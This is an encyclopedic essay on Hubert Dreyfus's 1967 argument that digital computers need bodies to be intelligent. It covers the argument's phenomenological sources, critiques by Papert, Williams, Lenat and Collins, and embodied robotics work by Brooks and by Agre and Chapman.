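# Hubert Dreyfus's 1967 argument that computers must have bodies to be intelligent

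## What Dreyfus argued in 1967

Hubert Dreyfus (1929–2017) was an American philosopher best known for his criticism of artificial intelligence (AI). The *Review of Metaphysics* published his paper "Why Computers Must Have Bodies in Order to Be Intelligent" in September 1967, when he was teaching at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Dreyfus argued that people rely on bodily skills and bodily needs to recognize things, use tools and handle everyday problems. He claimed that no digital computer could reproduce these skills and needs, even if it controlled a robot arm. He used "digital computer" to mean a machine that works on discrete, fully specified symbols by explicit steps.

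Dreyfus restated the argument twice. The longer version, in *What Computers Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1972), has a chapter each on the body, the situation and human needs. His 1974 article "Artificial Intelligence", in the *Annals of the American Academy of Political and Social Science*, largely follows the 1967 paper. Anthony Oettinger, the Harvard computer scientist who wrote the preface to the 1972 book, found it curious that a philosopher would attribute the limits of computers more to their lack of a body than to their lack of a mind.

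### Simon's forecasts and the RAND report

Brey (2001), in *Hubert Dreyfus*, dates the birth of AI as a field to a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College. The dominant approach at the time, symbolic AI, was to write programs that manipulate explicit symbols by rules. In 1957, Herbert Simon, one of its founders, predicted that within ten years a digital computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new mathematical theorem, and write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. He also predicted that most theories in psychology would by then take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about programs.

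Two years before the deadline, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, compared these forecasts with what programs could do. Arthur Samuel's checkers program had beaten a former Connecticut champion, and the Logic Theorist, by Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Simon, had proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*. But the same three researchers' chess program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves, and five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation without getting a usable system. Dreyfus saw the same pattern everywhere, with early success followed by a stall. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a hostile reply from MIT's AI project, Papert (1968) disputed this history and reported that a newer chess program had since beaten Dreyfus.

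In 1965 Dreyfus argued that progress had stalled because programs lacked certain human abilities. People can keep countless possibly relevant facts at the fringe of attention, tell what is essential from what is not, and leave an ambiguity unresolved until it matters. He thought progress on the hard problems would have to wait for a different kind of computer, whose only existing prototype was the human brain. In 1967 he added that computers must have bodies to be intelligent. Papert noticed that Dreyfus now had two answers to what people have and computers lack, bodies and special ways of processing information, and that the idea about bodies was credited to another philosopher, Samuel Todes.

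### Husserl, Merleau-Ponty and Todes

Most of the new material came from phenomenology, the philosophical study of how people experience things. Dreyfus took the idea of horizons from phenomenology's founder, Edmund Husserl. When someone attends to an object, everything else becomes an indefinite background that still affects how the object looks. Husserl called this background the outer horizon. The object also has an inner horizon. Someone who looks at the front of a house sees a house with a back and an inside, without first registering a façade and inferring the rest. Dreyfus thought a computer could have no counterpart to either horizon, because it must take up each bit of information explicitly or not at all.

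Husserl had located these expectations in consciousness, but Maurice Merleau-Ponty, the French phenomenologist on whom Dreyfus relied most, located them in the body. Dreyfus's example in the 1972 book is rhythm. A listener who has caught a rhythm is physically ready for the next beat, and can't state this readiness as a rule and consider it apart from the act of anticipating. Dreyfus also took from Merleau-Ponty the idea of maximum grasp, the best practical hold on a thing or situation. Someone exploring an object keeps adjusting until they are coping with it, rather than checking off its features. What counts as coping depends on what they want and what the situation offers.

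Todes contributed an account of needs in which a person with a need does not at first know what it is a need for. The person feels restless and searches until something satisfies the need, and that thing then seems to have been what was missing all along. Todes called the first satisfaction of a need a creative discovery. He also described experience as fields within fields, which a person's interests organize before any separate fact appears in them.

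### The premises

Dreyfus did not number his premises. Put in order, they run roughly like this:

1. A digital computer handles only determinate data, and handles them only by definite rules.
2. Recognizing everyday things takes a global anticipation, a partly indefinite expectation of a whole that gives its parts their meaning. Solving an ill-defined problem takes a sense of what is relevant before anyone has sorted the facts.
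3. In people, the global anticipation comes from bodily skill, and the sense of relevance comes from bodily needs and the concerns that grow out of them.
4. Determinate data and rules cannot reproduce such skills and needs, and attaching mechanical limbs to the computer does not help.

It follows that a digital computer, with or without a robot body, will fail at recognition and everyday problems wherever these need human flexibility. Dreyfus already stated the first premise explicitly in the 1967 paper, where he wrote, in a passage that Papert quoted, that a computer "must operate on completely determinate data according to strictly defined rules". He supported the other premises with examples.

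### Milk, silk and the blind man's stick

In the 1972 version, Dreyfus began with cases where the whole determines what its parts are. The notes of a melody get their values from the melody. A hazy layer on an apple looks like dust to someone who thinks the apple is wax, and like moisture to someone who thinks it is fresh. He found speech the most striking case. Machines of the time could identify about 20 to 100 sound patterns. Oettinger had explained that they measured some features of the sound, treated the measurements as coordinates in a space, and divided the space into blocks, one for each pattern. With more patterns, the blocks became too small and crowded for the machine to separate. Human listeners, by contrast, hear the same sound waves as different phonemes (the sound units that distinguish words) depending on the meaning they expect.

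The milk example shows an anticipation going wrong. Someone reaches for a glass of water, gets milk by mistake, and takes a sip. According to Dreyfus, in *What Computers Can't Do*, the drinker at first tastes neither water nor milk, only a mouthful of something they want to spit out. If they hit on the right meaning soon enough, they taste milk, and only then can they tell whether it is fresh or sour. Dreyfus argued that the drinker tries the meaning "milk" and not "gasoline" because they are at a meal, which has already narrowed what they expect.

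This is good evidence that expectation shapes what people taste, but weaker evidence that the expectation could not be a rule. A program might hold a list of drinks that are likely at a meal and try them one after another, and Dreyfus granted in the book that a computer could test a series of hypotheses against fixed data. He thought it lacked the give and take in which the data are as unsettled as the expectation. He made this point against the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who had described a rhythm as a whole that gives its beats their meaning and had then called that whole a plan. Much of the case against digital computers depends on Dreyfus's objection that a programmer can write down a plan separately from the items it organizes, whereas a syncopated beat does not exist outside a rhythm and the rhythm is only the organization of its beats.

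Dreyfus used the example of silk to bring the body into his argument. To feel silk as silk, a person must learn to move the hand in a certain way, or be ready to, and must have certain expectations. Before that, he wrote, following Merleau-Ponty, there are only confused sensations. A person can also use this kind of skill with different parts of the body and different senses, recognizing a rough surface with the hands, with the feet or even by looking. He thought a computer would need one list of traits for the object as seen and another for the object as touched, and would then have to compare them.

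Dreyfus applies the same idea to tools. A blind man who examines his stick notices its weight and smoothness. When he walks with it, he notices the kerb and is no longer aware of the stick pressing on his palm. He can touch things with the tip without knowing its position in space.

To explain how someone could acquire such a skill without geometry, Dreyfus asked his readers to imagine waving a hand about at random. The hand happens to touch something, and the touch satisfies a need to cope with things. The person can then repeat whatever they did, this time in order to touch, following only the principle "Do that again." Science may describe the movement by physical laws, but the person has not used those laws to produce it. The story is plausible, but it leaves open what a nervous system has to retain in order to do "that" a second time, the kind of question Dreyfus left to neurophysiologists.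 It therefore does not show that a computer could not retain the same thing.

Dreyfus contrasted this with the robot that Marvin Minsky's group was building at MIT, an arm and hand with a television eye. To pick up a block, the computer had to locate the block and the arm, both in the same space, and calculate how to bring them together. Points that are close together in space can be far apart for a reaching arm. Nobody, for example, scratches their back by slightly extending the movement for scratching an ear. People have a sense of this from living in their bodies, but the programmer had to calculate it, and the calculation grew with every joint.

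### The racehorse bet

The argument about relevance is older than the argument about the body, since its example of betting on a horse already appears in the 1965 report. Someone placing a bet usually looks at the horse's age, jockey and past performance. Dreyfus allowed that a machine using only these facts might do better than the average handicapper. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may just have had a fight with the owner, and occasionally such a fact decides the race. If the machine examines every possibly relevant fact, it never finishes, but if it leaves some out, it will sometimes do worse than an intelligent person with the same information. Dreyfus's point was that human gamblers, though they don't know everything, can see the relevance of an odd fact when they come across it.

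In the 1972 book, Dreyfus used an elaboration by the philosopher Charles Taylor to argue that labelling the stored facts by subject would not solve the problem. Suppose the jockey's mother died yesterday. People often do less than their best after a bereavement, but nobody would have filed that fact under horse racing, because it bears on endlessly many other things. A broader search, from "jockey" to "man" and "horse", would bring up everything the machine has stored about centaurs. The human gambler wants a winner and has a sense of what it is to strain for a win, so the danger that the jockey will ride badly stands out when the gambler reads the obituary column.

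Another fix is to give the machine goals by supplying a table of objectives and priorities. Dreyfus replied that a program has to consult such a table at set points, and that every entry must be specific in advance. Human concerns constantly organize what a person notices, and they become only as specific as the situation requires. Dreyfus drew here on Todes's account of needs. A man who falls in love did not need that particular woman beforehand, but once in love he needs her specifically and sees himself as having lacked her all along, so no table drawn up earlier could have included that need.

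The link to the body is looser here than in the silk example. Dreyfus wrote that bodily needs "directly or indirectly" give people their sense of the task at hand, and "indirectly" has to cover many motives, including the wish to win a bet. His best illustration is love, and he added that culture can modify and override even instinctual needs. A critic could accept that relevance depends on having concerns and still ask why those concerns must be bodily.

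### Three functions of the body

The 1972 book condenses the account into three functions that the body contributes and that, Dreyfus wrote, no one had yet even conceived of in a digital program:

1. It supplies the inner horizon, a partly indefinite anticipation of data that are themselves partly indefinite. A digital program, he thought, could anticipate only fully specified alternatives or wholly unspecified ones.
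2. It makes this anticipation global, so that the anticipation determines the meaning of the details it takes in and the details determine it in turn.
3. It lets the anticipation transfer from one sense to another and from one organ of action to another.

All of these belong to the general ability to acquire bodily skills. Dreyfus argued that this ability lets a person get around in the world without having to formalize it, an infinite task that would mean stating everything the person's activities require as explicit data and rules. He therefore saw embodiment as more than the control of moving parts.

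### What the claim covers

Dreyfus thought it was useless to give a digital computer a body, although the title of his 1967 paper sounds like advice to do so. He used "body" to mean both a system of nerves and muscles and a person's felt power to move and handle things. He wrote in the book that no digital computer programmed with heuristics (rules of thumb that often work but are not certain to), "even one on wheels which can operate manipulators", could reproduce such a body.

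In the same chapter, Dreyfus assumed that nothing in principle ruled out an artificial embodied agent, if its builders used "components sufficiently like those which make up a human being", so he was not claiming that only living things can be intelligent. He thought the question was philosophically interesting only for robots with digital computers inside. He did not say how much likeness is sufficient. From his other remarks, it seems to matter that the components work as he supposed the brain does, like an analogue device in which forces settle into equilibrium, without a program applying separate rules to separate data.

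It is harder to settle how strong Dreyfus meant the claim to be, because he moved between two versions. In the strong version, success is impossible in principle. He wrote in 1972 that if the body is indispensable and a digital computer cannot simulate it, the project of AI is "doomed from the start". In the weaker version, nobody has given a good reason to expect success. At one point in the 1965 report he concluded only that there was "no reason to expect continuing progress", and in the 1967 paper he found it "hard to imagine" how a computer could use an indefinite expectation of a whole to determine its parts. Later, answering a review by the philosopher Bernard Williams in the *New York Review of Books*, Dreyfus conceded that a catalogue of AI's failures does not prove intelligent machines impossible, but said it was up to the optimists to show that programmers could either ignore the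 human context or program it.

In 1965 Dreyfus had granted that a digital computer can in principle simulate any physical system that processes information, including the brain. This concession also limits the strong version of his argument. He dismissed such a simulation as impractical because nobody had the equations, and solving them for even the simplest reaction would take far too long. He added that it would process information about physics and chemistry, not the information that the brain itself processes. Even if he was right, the machine would presumably still behave as the brain does. The claim of impossibility in principle is therefore best read as applying to programs that represent the everyday world as facts and apply rules to them, not to everything that digital hardware could ever run.

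### From how people do it to how any machine must

Nearly all of Dreyfus's examples concern how people do things, so he needed a further argument to reach a conclusion about what machines can do. In the 1967 passage that Papert quoted, he acknowledged that workers in AI might reply that a quite different method could do the same job, even if people use some holistic approach. His answer drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on family resemblance. Two people can look like members of one family without having any exactly similar trait in common. Others see the likeness by starting from a typical case and passing through intermediate ones. Dreyfus argued that recognition from a specific list of traits can never be as open as this.

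If he was right, this rules out programs that work from lists of traits. To rule out every digital computer, he needed to show that determinate data and rules always amount to such a list or to something just as rigid, and Papert immediately asked why a program could not use intermediate cases as well. Dreyfus's discussion of touch has the same gap. People may well reach for things without calculating, but a machine that calculated fast enough would also reach them. Dreyfus had made a similar admission about methods in 1965, when he wrote that there was no way to set a limit on how closely clever heuristics might approximate human results. His case against machines that do the job differently from people therefore depended a good deal on practical considerations, such as the number of facts, the time the calculations take and the record of stalled projects.

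That makes the argument open to test. Unlike Simon he set no dates, and he seldom said how well a machine would have to perform to count against him, but the tasks are definite enough:

- Dictation. In the 1972 book Dreyfus wrote that no one knew how to begin making a versatile machine that turns speech into typed text, and that further progress was unlikely. By Papert's account a robot that takes dictation was among the examples in the 1967 paper too.
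- Recognition of everyday objects. Digital computers would manage patterns that a few specific traits define. They would not manage varied or distorted ones, or those held together only by family resemblance.
- Ill-defined problems. The 1965 report calls a whole class of activities "totally intractable" for digital computers, including riddles, the everyday use of language, translation that depends on context, and any problem where the solver must first work out what is relevant. The racehorse bet stands for this class in the 1972 book.
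- Ping-pong. The MIT machine took minutes to pick up a block, Dreyfus wrote in 1967, and a more flexible arm would need longer calculations still, all of which it would have to complete before the ball arrived. He called the outlook "not very promising", and repeated the judgment in 1972.

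## The reply that an intelligent being needs little or no body

Papert opened his memo of January 1968 by mocking the ping-pong example, but most of the memo is about Dreyfus's reasoning. Dreyfus thought people have two things that computers lack: bodies and special ways of processing information. Papert set bodies aside and addressed the second, but his objections still affect the argument about the body. Dreyfus brought in the body because he thought determinate data and rules could not account for recognition or for a sense of what is relevant. If a program can recognize things and judge what is relevant, it doesn't matter to an engineer that people use their bodies to do so.

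### Papert's objections

In another 1967 paper, "Phenomenology and Artificial Intelligence", Dreyfus had asked how a determinate process could give rise to an experience of indeterminacy. Papert answered that by the same reasoning one would have to reject neurology along with AI, since one could equally ask how small neural activity gives rise to an experience of largeness. A clear blue sky looks unbroken, although the retina is a mosaic of separate cells. People can't infer how their own brains work from how thinking feels, still less how a machine would have to work to get the same result. The silk example is open to the same objection. A person may well feel only confused sensations until the hand moves in the right way, but this description of the experience doesn't explain what controls the hand.

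Papert also accused Dreyfus of the "unthinkable fallacy", which is to declare a procedure impossible because one cannot think how to carry it out. In 1965 Dreyfus had written that each word in a sentence helps to fix the context and the context helps to fix each word, so a computer would have to settle every word before it could settle any. Papert compared this with the equations x + y = 101 and x − y = 99. Neither unknown can be settled before the other, but together the equations give x = 100 and y = 1. A program can treat "x" as a completely definite symbol before its value is known, so "determinate data" can include things that are still undecided. Papert also described a program by Adolfo Guzman that divided a line drawing of a scene into separate solid objects. The program used places where one edge runs into another to form a T. Each was ambiguous by itself, but the program combined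 them to interpret the whole drawing.

The equations show that mutual dependence is not a logical trap. They are less like the sip of milk, because whoever solves them knows from the start what the unknowns are and what would count as a solution. Papert expected Dreyfus to object that he had meant something subtler, and complained that Dreyfus had never explained what it was.

On the racehorse bet, Papert replied that a machine that leaves out some facts will sometimes do worse than an intelligent person, but so will anyone else who is not superhumanly quick and well informed.

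Papert's remaining complaint was about computing capacity. He wrote that Dreyfus's theory of computation took account of no number between "twenty" and "enormous". Dreyfus wrote as if a program had to search its facts one by one, like someone reading a whole telephone directory to find a number, but programmers already had better methods, such as alphabetical order. And if the machines of the 1960s were too small for a task, a machine with a million times the capacity might not be.

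Dreyfus (1992) offered a partial answer in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, the third edition of his book. He argued that the more facts a symbolic program has about a situation, the longer it takes to find the relevant ones, whereas a person who knows more finds them more easily. If he is right, extra capacity only postpones the problem. But his argument applies only to programs built from facts and rules, and Papert objected that Dreyfus kept treating those as the only possible programs.

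### Brothers, games and a sealed machine

Papert also challenged Dreyfus's use of family resemblance, which was meant to show that no alternative method could match human recognition. He asked what it means for two brothers to have no "exactly similar" trait in common. Suppose both have their father's big nose. If their noses must be exactly the same size to count as a common trait, then even two views of one man have no trait in common, and even the crudest programs don't use such traits. If a rough likeness is enough, a program can record that both noses are larger than average, and Dreyfus cannot know that it will do worse than people.

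The face-recognition programs of the time were poor. The simplest combined a few measurements from a photograph, such as the length of the nose and the distance between the eyes, and were not good enough to identify a wanted criminal. Papert attributed many of their errors to the missing third dimension, since measurements from a flat photograph miss sunken cheeks or a protruding chin. A group in Texas had begun writing programs to reconstruct the face in three dimensions. Papert was sure these would do better but would not guess by how much.

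On Dreyfus's intermediate cases, Papert pointed to a program by Thomas Evans that solved geometric puzzles by finding the changes that turn one figure into another. He saw no reason why a program could not do the same with faces. One might object that such a program would have only a fixed set of changes, such as enlarging the nose, while people can compare faces in any way they like. Papert doubted that people are so free, and he denied that this freedom would make anyone better at comparing faces.

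He could point to Dreyfus's 1967 loss to MacHACK, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT. A story later spread that Dreyfus had said no computer would ever play good chess, or even beat a ten-year-old. Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT still can't do (but we might do with it)*, traced the claim about the ten-year-old to Dreyfus's account of a single game in 1960. They found that his 1965 report implies computers can play chess in principle, though it also classes chess as "uncomputable" in practice.

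Papert then turned to the looser family resemblance among the things people call games. Dictionary definitions of "game" fail because solitaire has no contest, and aerobatic flying has one but isn't usually called a game. Dreyfus took this as a sign that people use such words without following rules. Papert asked readers to imagine a sealed computer that sorts cubes into two stacks. Observers without a copy of the program would soon find rough descriptions of what it was doing, but might never find the exact criterion. They might even conclude that no program could simulate a computer. The program's instructions move data around in memory and do not mention cubes or edges, so the observers' failure to state the rule in those terms does not show that the machine runs without rules.

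This is Papert's best argument, because it separates two meanings of "formalization". One is stating a person's know-how as rules about everyday things such as milk, silk or games. The other is specifying a mechanism that behaves as the person does. Dreyfus had good evidence that stating the rules is very hard, but his conclusion about all digital computers needed evidence about specifying the mechanism.

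By 1992 Dreyfus had moved some way towards this distinction. Critics had objected that he and his brother Stuart described only how expertise feels. The brothers first suggested that the brain might store something like holograms of past situations, an idea Dreyfus later called unconvincing. He found a better answer in neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from numerical weights adjusted on examples rather than from hand-written rules. These networks showed that skilled responses need not come from rules about the features of a situation. But they ran on digital computers, so his answer made the 1967 conclusion harder to defend in its general form.

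Papert admitted that he could not show a machine doing what Dreyfus said people do with family resemblance. He had shown only that Dreyfus had not proved it impossible. Dreyfus agreed in 1992 that nobody had such a proof, even against AI based on facts and rules.

### Williams on artificial organisms

Dreyfus admitted that an artificial organism might be intelligent so long as it was not a digital computer. In his review of Dreyfus's 1972 book, Bernard Williams replied that anyone with enough physical knowledge to build such an organism would understand it. He saw no clear reason why a digital machine could not then model the organism, even if it turned out to be an analogue system. John Haugeland, a philosopher who took Dreyfus's side, quoted the passage in a letter that The New York Review of Books printed in June 1974.

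Haugeland replied that the brain may not divide into parts with separate functions. Cell walls divide its tissue, but its functions might blend into one another, in which case a digital simulation might be impossible even in principle. He called this position conjectural. It also goes further than Dreyfus did in 1965, when he granted that a digital computer could in principle simulate the brain.

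Many of Dreyfus's arguments depend on the unity of the human cultural world, and Williams also asked how these were supposed to apply to other intelligent organisms, such as simpler animals. It is a good question for a theory of the body, since animals have bodily skills and needs without human culture. Dreyfus did not address it in his letter. He wrote that intelligence is "not a piecemeal affair", and that a computer with no concept of giving, needing or wanting would not be intelligent however well it answered questions about blocks. That makes needs essential, but as part of a shared human life, and a critic might think a machine could learn about that life without having a body.

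### Madeleine

The AI researcher Douglas Lenat was running Cyc, a ten-year project to write down the knowledge that people take for granted when they read an encyclopedia, such as the fact that when George Bush is in Washington, his left foot is there too. The neurologist Oliver Sacks had described a woman named Madeleine who was blind from birth, used a wheelchair and could not use her hands to read braille. Other people read books to her, and she acquired common sense and became completely fluent in speech. Lenat concluded from her case that a computer could also become fluent without a human-like body.

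Madeleine could not see and had little chance to explore things by hand, yet she could talk about the world as other people do. Her case is difficult to explain for anyone who takes the silk example as a model of all understanding.

Dreyfus answered in the 1992 introduction that Madeleine was nothing like a computer. She was expert at dealing with people. She had physical and emotional feelings, and a body with an inside and an outside that other people could move around in the world. These let her imagine what the books described and share to some extent in how other people encounter things. He wrote that assuming her body and imagination made no difference "begs the question".

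Dreyfus found support in one of Lenat's examples: "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it." If the second sentence is changed to "She pressed her nose up against it", "it" refers to the window. Dreyfus thought that readers work this out by imagining how they would feel and how they would get closer to something behind a barrier. Lenat planned to describe perception, emotion and movement in enough detail for Cyc to reason about them. Lenat even held that metaphors are ultimately based on bodily basics such as up, forward, pain and cold, and Dreyfus remarked that this did not seem to bother him.

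Dreyfus was right that the case does not settle the matter for computers, because Madeleine had a good deal of body left. But his answer weakens his position. In 1972 he had said that the body contributes active skills, such as moving the hand to feel silk, whereas here he says it contributes feelings, a sense of inside and outside, and imagination. He also claimed only that these might be necessary for acquiring common sense from books, so Lenat could still try to do without them.

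### Interactional expertise

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science at Cardiff University, agreed with Lenat about Madeleine but did not share his hopes for computers. In *Expertise revisited I* (2016), Collins and Robert Evans recall that Collins thought computers could not be intelligent because nobody could socialize them, that is, bring them into the life of a community.

Collins's central idea is interactional expertise, which he defined in *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* (Collins, 2004) as the ability to converse expertly about a practical skill without being able to practise it. People learn it by spending time talking with practitioners. His main example was himself. In 1972 he began studying the physicists who try to detect gravitational waves, and he eventually learned enough to pass as one of them in imitation games, in which a judge questions a real expert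 and a pretender and tries to tell them apart.

Collins (2020), in *Interactional Imogen*, argued that the physicists themselves depend on the same ability. Each specialist can do one or two of the field's practical jobs and relies on a common language to understand the others well enough to coordinate with the people who do them. An outsider who speaks this language fluently therefore differs from any one specialist by perhaps a single practical skill. Collins did not think talk could replace practice altogether. Nobody learns to ride a bicycle from conversation, and a group that only talked could never have created the language of gravitational-wave physics.

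On this view, the body is important to the community, but an individual member needs little of one. Collins and Dreyfus both used Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could speak, we would not understand it. Dreyfus thought we would not understand the lion because its body and activities are so different from ours. Its legs don't bend for sitting, so it would not have the concept of a chair. Collins replied in 1996 that what matters is who the lion lives among. A cub that had the potential for conversation and grew up among people who sit on chairs "would learn to recognise chairs as it learned to speak our language".

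Dreyfus did not accept this. He told Collins that Collins might have mastered surgeons' talk but did not understand surgery "unless you can tell thousands of different cuts from each other" (quoted in Collins 2007, *Response to Selinger on Dreyfus*). Collins answered that a person can speak fluently about the purpose of the cuts without being able to tell them apart by sight, and can learn to talk as blind people do about their sticks without being blind or using a stick.

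Dreyfus and Collins partly disagreed about what to call understanding. Dreyfus could accept that Collins passed as a physicist and still say that Collins lacked full understanding. But most of the tasks Dreyfus had set for computers, such as dictation and translation, call for performance, and Collins's kind of fluency might be enough for those. According to Collins, Dreyfus also had to maintain that no sports coach could be good without having played at the highest level, which is hard to believe.

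### Selinger's objections

The philosopher Evan Selinger defended Dreyfus. In *On interactional expertise*, Selinger and Mix (2004) argued that Collins misunderstood embodiment, in part by treating the body as a sum of parts that can be subtracted one at a time. In a later exchange, *Interactional expertise and embodiment* (Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins, 2007), Selinger challenged Collins to show how an entity with no body could become fluent in any language. Collins conceded that he had shown less about the irrelevance of the body than he had thought. He still considered the body required by Selinger's argument to be a "vestigial thing", and wanted researchers to find out how the capacity for socialization changes as the body becomes more minimal. Dreyfus thought that both had a point, but that Collins still overlooked the importance of bodily engagement for full understanding.

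Selinger (2008) also argued, in *Collins's incorrect depiction of Dreyfus's critique of artificial intelligence*, that Collins had misread Dreyfus. Selinger said Dreyfus never meant his philosophy of embodiment as a criticism of every possible form of AI. In his reply, Collins admitted that he had always taken Dreyfus to be making a general point about bodies and intelligence. He blamed Dreyfus's titles and phrasing, and said that if Selinger was right, his views and Dreyfus's were closer than he had supposed.

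The texts give each of them some support. The 1967 argument is about digital computers, and the 1972 book leaves room for other machines. But in 1992 Dreyfus referred to "my claim that an intelligence needs a body", without mentioning symbolic programs. That claim needs separate support, because the limits of facts and rules don't show that a machine that works differently would need a body.

### Three senses of "body"

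In 2020, three years after Dreyfus's death, Collins revised his own position. He now thought that the debate had run together three things:

- The individual body is the one that a particular person has, with whatever it can or cannot do.
- The species body is the kind of body typical of a species, which has shaped the evolution of its brain and its organs of speech.
- The generalized body is a body with the basic senses that people and many animals share, such as a sense of up and down, of front and back, of movement and of gravity.

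Madeleine had an unusual individual body, but she had a human brain, and human brains evolved along with human bodies. Collins now called his earlier agreement with Lenat "over-hasty". If her case showed that bodies don't matter for language, then a cat or a chimpanzee that grew up in a human home should become fluent too, and none has. The example of the talking lion had the same problem, since lions have not evolved brains that can learn to talk. Collins thought Dreyfus's argument would have been easier to defend if it had started from the species body.

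This concession gives Dreyfus only limited support. Cats and chimpanzees fail to become fluent because fluency requires a suitable brain, and evolution may have needed a certain kind of body to produce one. But this does not show that such a brain, once it exists, needs the body to learn. Collins accepted that if engineers could build a machine that worked like a human brain, it might learn any human culture from conversation alone. He left open whether they could build one without developing it in a body.

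The generalized body is harder to dismiss, because every person and animal in the debate has one. Madeleine had one, and so did Collins when he was among the physicists, so neither case can show whether a speaker could do without it. Collins thought that defenders of the generalized body still had to prove it necessary, and complained that they had never said how many senses one could remove before too little of a body was left. He suggested that a computer might have sensors for gravity and for up and down, but some defenders would probably deny that sensors amount to senses.

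## The reply that the body matters and can be engineered

Another group of researchers agreed that intelligence needs a body and thought that engineers could build one. Some of them had learned of the need for a body from Dreyfus. Others reached similar conclusions on their own, so a resemblance to his views does not alone show his influence.

### Brooks's layered robots

In the early 1980s, mobile robots usually worked in a cycle. The computer built a model of the room from the robot's sensors, worked out a series of movements within the model, and then had the robot carry them out. If someone moved a chair in the meantime, the plan could fail. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, did away with the central model. He divided the control system into layers, each of which connected sensors to motors and produced a complete behaviour of its own. His first robot of this kind, Allen, had a ring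 of sonar sensors and three layers:

1. The lowest layer kept Allen from hitting things. It treated each sonar echo as a push away from an object, stronger when the object was nearer, and moved the robot in the direction of the combined push.
2. The second layer made Allen wander by choosing a random heading every ten seconds or so. The lowest layer still added its pushes to that heading.
3. The third layer looked for distant open places and steered towards one, overriding the random heading. It used the turning of the wheels to check how far off course the lower layers had pushed the robot.

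If someone steps in front of Allen as it crosses a room, the lowest layer makes it swerve because the echoes are closer, and the third layer then corrects the course. No part of the program identifies a person or redraws a map. Herbert, a later robot that collected empty drink cans, even used the outside world to coordinate its parts. The program that found a can turned the robot to face it and stopped. The arm's program began to reach when it detected that the wheels were still, without any message from the program that found the can.

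Brooks's slogan that the world is its own best model closely resembles Dreyfus's 1972 claim that the meaningful objects people live among are "the world itself", not a model stored in the brain. But Brooks denied any philosophical debt. His 1991 paper "Intelligence without representation" has a section headed "It isn't German philosophy", where he acknowledged similarities to work inspired by the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, such as Agre and Chapman's. He said his own approach rested "purely on engineering considerations". In a 2002 book he wrote that Dreyfus was right that the way people operate in the world is tied to having a body, though this doesn't show that he learned the idea from Dreyfus.

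Brooks's 1991 paper, "Intelligence without Representation", makes a weaker claim than its title suggests. A history with the same title quotes his later complaint that critics took him to be ruling out all representation. He had rejected traditional representation schemes and explicit representations of goals, but he allowed "partial models of the world".

Brooks's robots ran on digital processors that followed definite rules, and they moved around cluttered offices without the calculations that had slowed the MIT arm. That counts against Dreyfus's assumption that a digital machine has to move by locating everything in one space. It is weaker evidence on recognition or relevance, since the designers had decided in advance which few signals would matter. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, agreed that a surprising amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning if a creature's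 perception is tuned to its task, but he thought there was a limit to what a creature could do without concepts.

### Pengi

Philip Agre acknowledged his debt to Dreyfus. As a graduate student at MIT, he filled notebooks with episodes from his daily life, such as cutlery sliding towards the waste disposal while he washed the dishes. He was looking for examples of planning, but he came to think that AI should start from routine dealings with a familiar world. To find words for this idea, he went to critics of AI, including Dreyfus and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, and they got him started on *Being and Time*. According to *Making AI Philosophical Again* (Masis, 2025), Agre drew especially on Heidegger's distinction between the ready-to-hand, such as a hammer in use, and the present-at-hand, such as a hammer that someone stops to examine.

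Agre and his fellow student David Chapman then wrote a program along these lines that played a video game called Pengo. In *Pengi* (1987), they described it as engaging in "complex, apparently planful activity" without explicit models of the world. The player steers a penguin through a maze of ice blocks while bees chase it, and both the penguin and the bees can kick blocks to make them slide (Spector, *Situated Activity*).

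Pengi used what Agre called deictic representation, which identifies things by their relation to the player and to what the player is doing, using descriptions such as "the bee that is chasing me" or "the block I am pushing". A conventional program would have given every bee a name and a position. In Pengi, if a different bee started chasing the player, the same description applied to it and the program responded in the same way. Pengi selected its next action anew at each moment.

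Agre later judged that Pengi was not the clear alternative he and Chapman had hoped for. The program saw the maze from above, as if from infinitely far away. Because Pengi had no body, he wrote, it had no strong sense of being anywhere in particular, so every visible part of the maze was always potentially relevant. This is some of the best evidence for Dreyfus in the engineering literature, because it comes from someone who tried to build the alternative. But a more limited point of view might have solved much of the problem, and a machine can have a point of view without anything like human needs.

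### Embodied cognitive science

In *The Embodied Mind* (1991), Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch argued that what an organism perceives depends on what its body enables it to do, and that its senses do not recover a ready-made world. They called this approach enactive and presented the book as a continuation of a programme that Merleau-Ponty had founded. They took from him the idea of the body as both a physical structure and something a person lives through. They also cited Dreyfus's criticism of symbolic AI, but their central idea of the body came directly from Merleau-Ponty and from biology.

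Later writers relied more on Dreyfus. In *Reconstructing the Cognitive World* (2005), the British philosopher Michael Wheeler used Dreyfus's reading of Heidegger to argue that a new, embodied cognitive science was already under way. Susser's *Artificial Intelligence and the Body* (2013) started from the claim that Dreyfus had shown the body to be fundamental to all intelligence. Susser took Merleau-Ponty's idea of "maximum grasp" largely from Dreyfus, who by then called it "maximum grip".

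### Dreyfus's verdict in 2007

In "Why Heideggerian AI Failed and How Fixing it Would Require Making it More Heideggerian" (2007), Dreyfus found something missing in each of these attempts, though he might have welcomed them as a vindication.

Dreyfus credited Brooks with getting rid of the central model. But Brooks's robots responded only to the few fixed features their sensors could pick up, and they did not learn. They therefore "finesse rather than solve" the frame problem, which for Dreyfus was the problem of telling what is relevant as a situation changes. He thought Agre had understood that people deal with things through their uses, but had then turned those uses into more facts for a program. In Pengi, a rule made the penguin kick a block when it was close enough, and the designers had decided in advance everything that could matter in the maze.

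Wheeler had defended action-oriented representations, which are temporary and tied to what an agent is doing, unlike a general map. Dreyfus replied that someone absorbed in a familiar activity needs no inner representations, because the situation draws a response from them directly. Dreyfus thought Wheeler had kept the old picture of a mind that solves problems about a world outside it.

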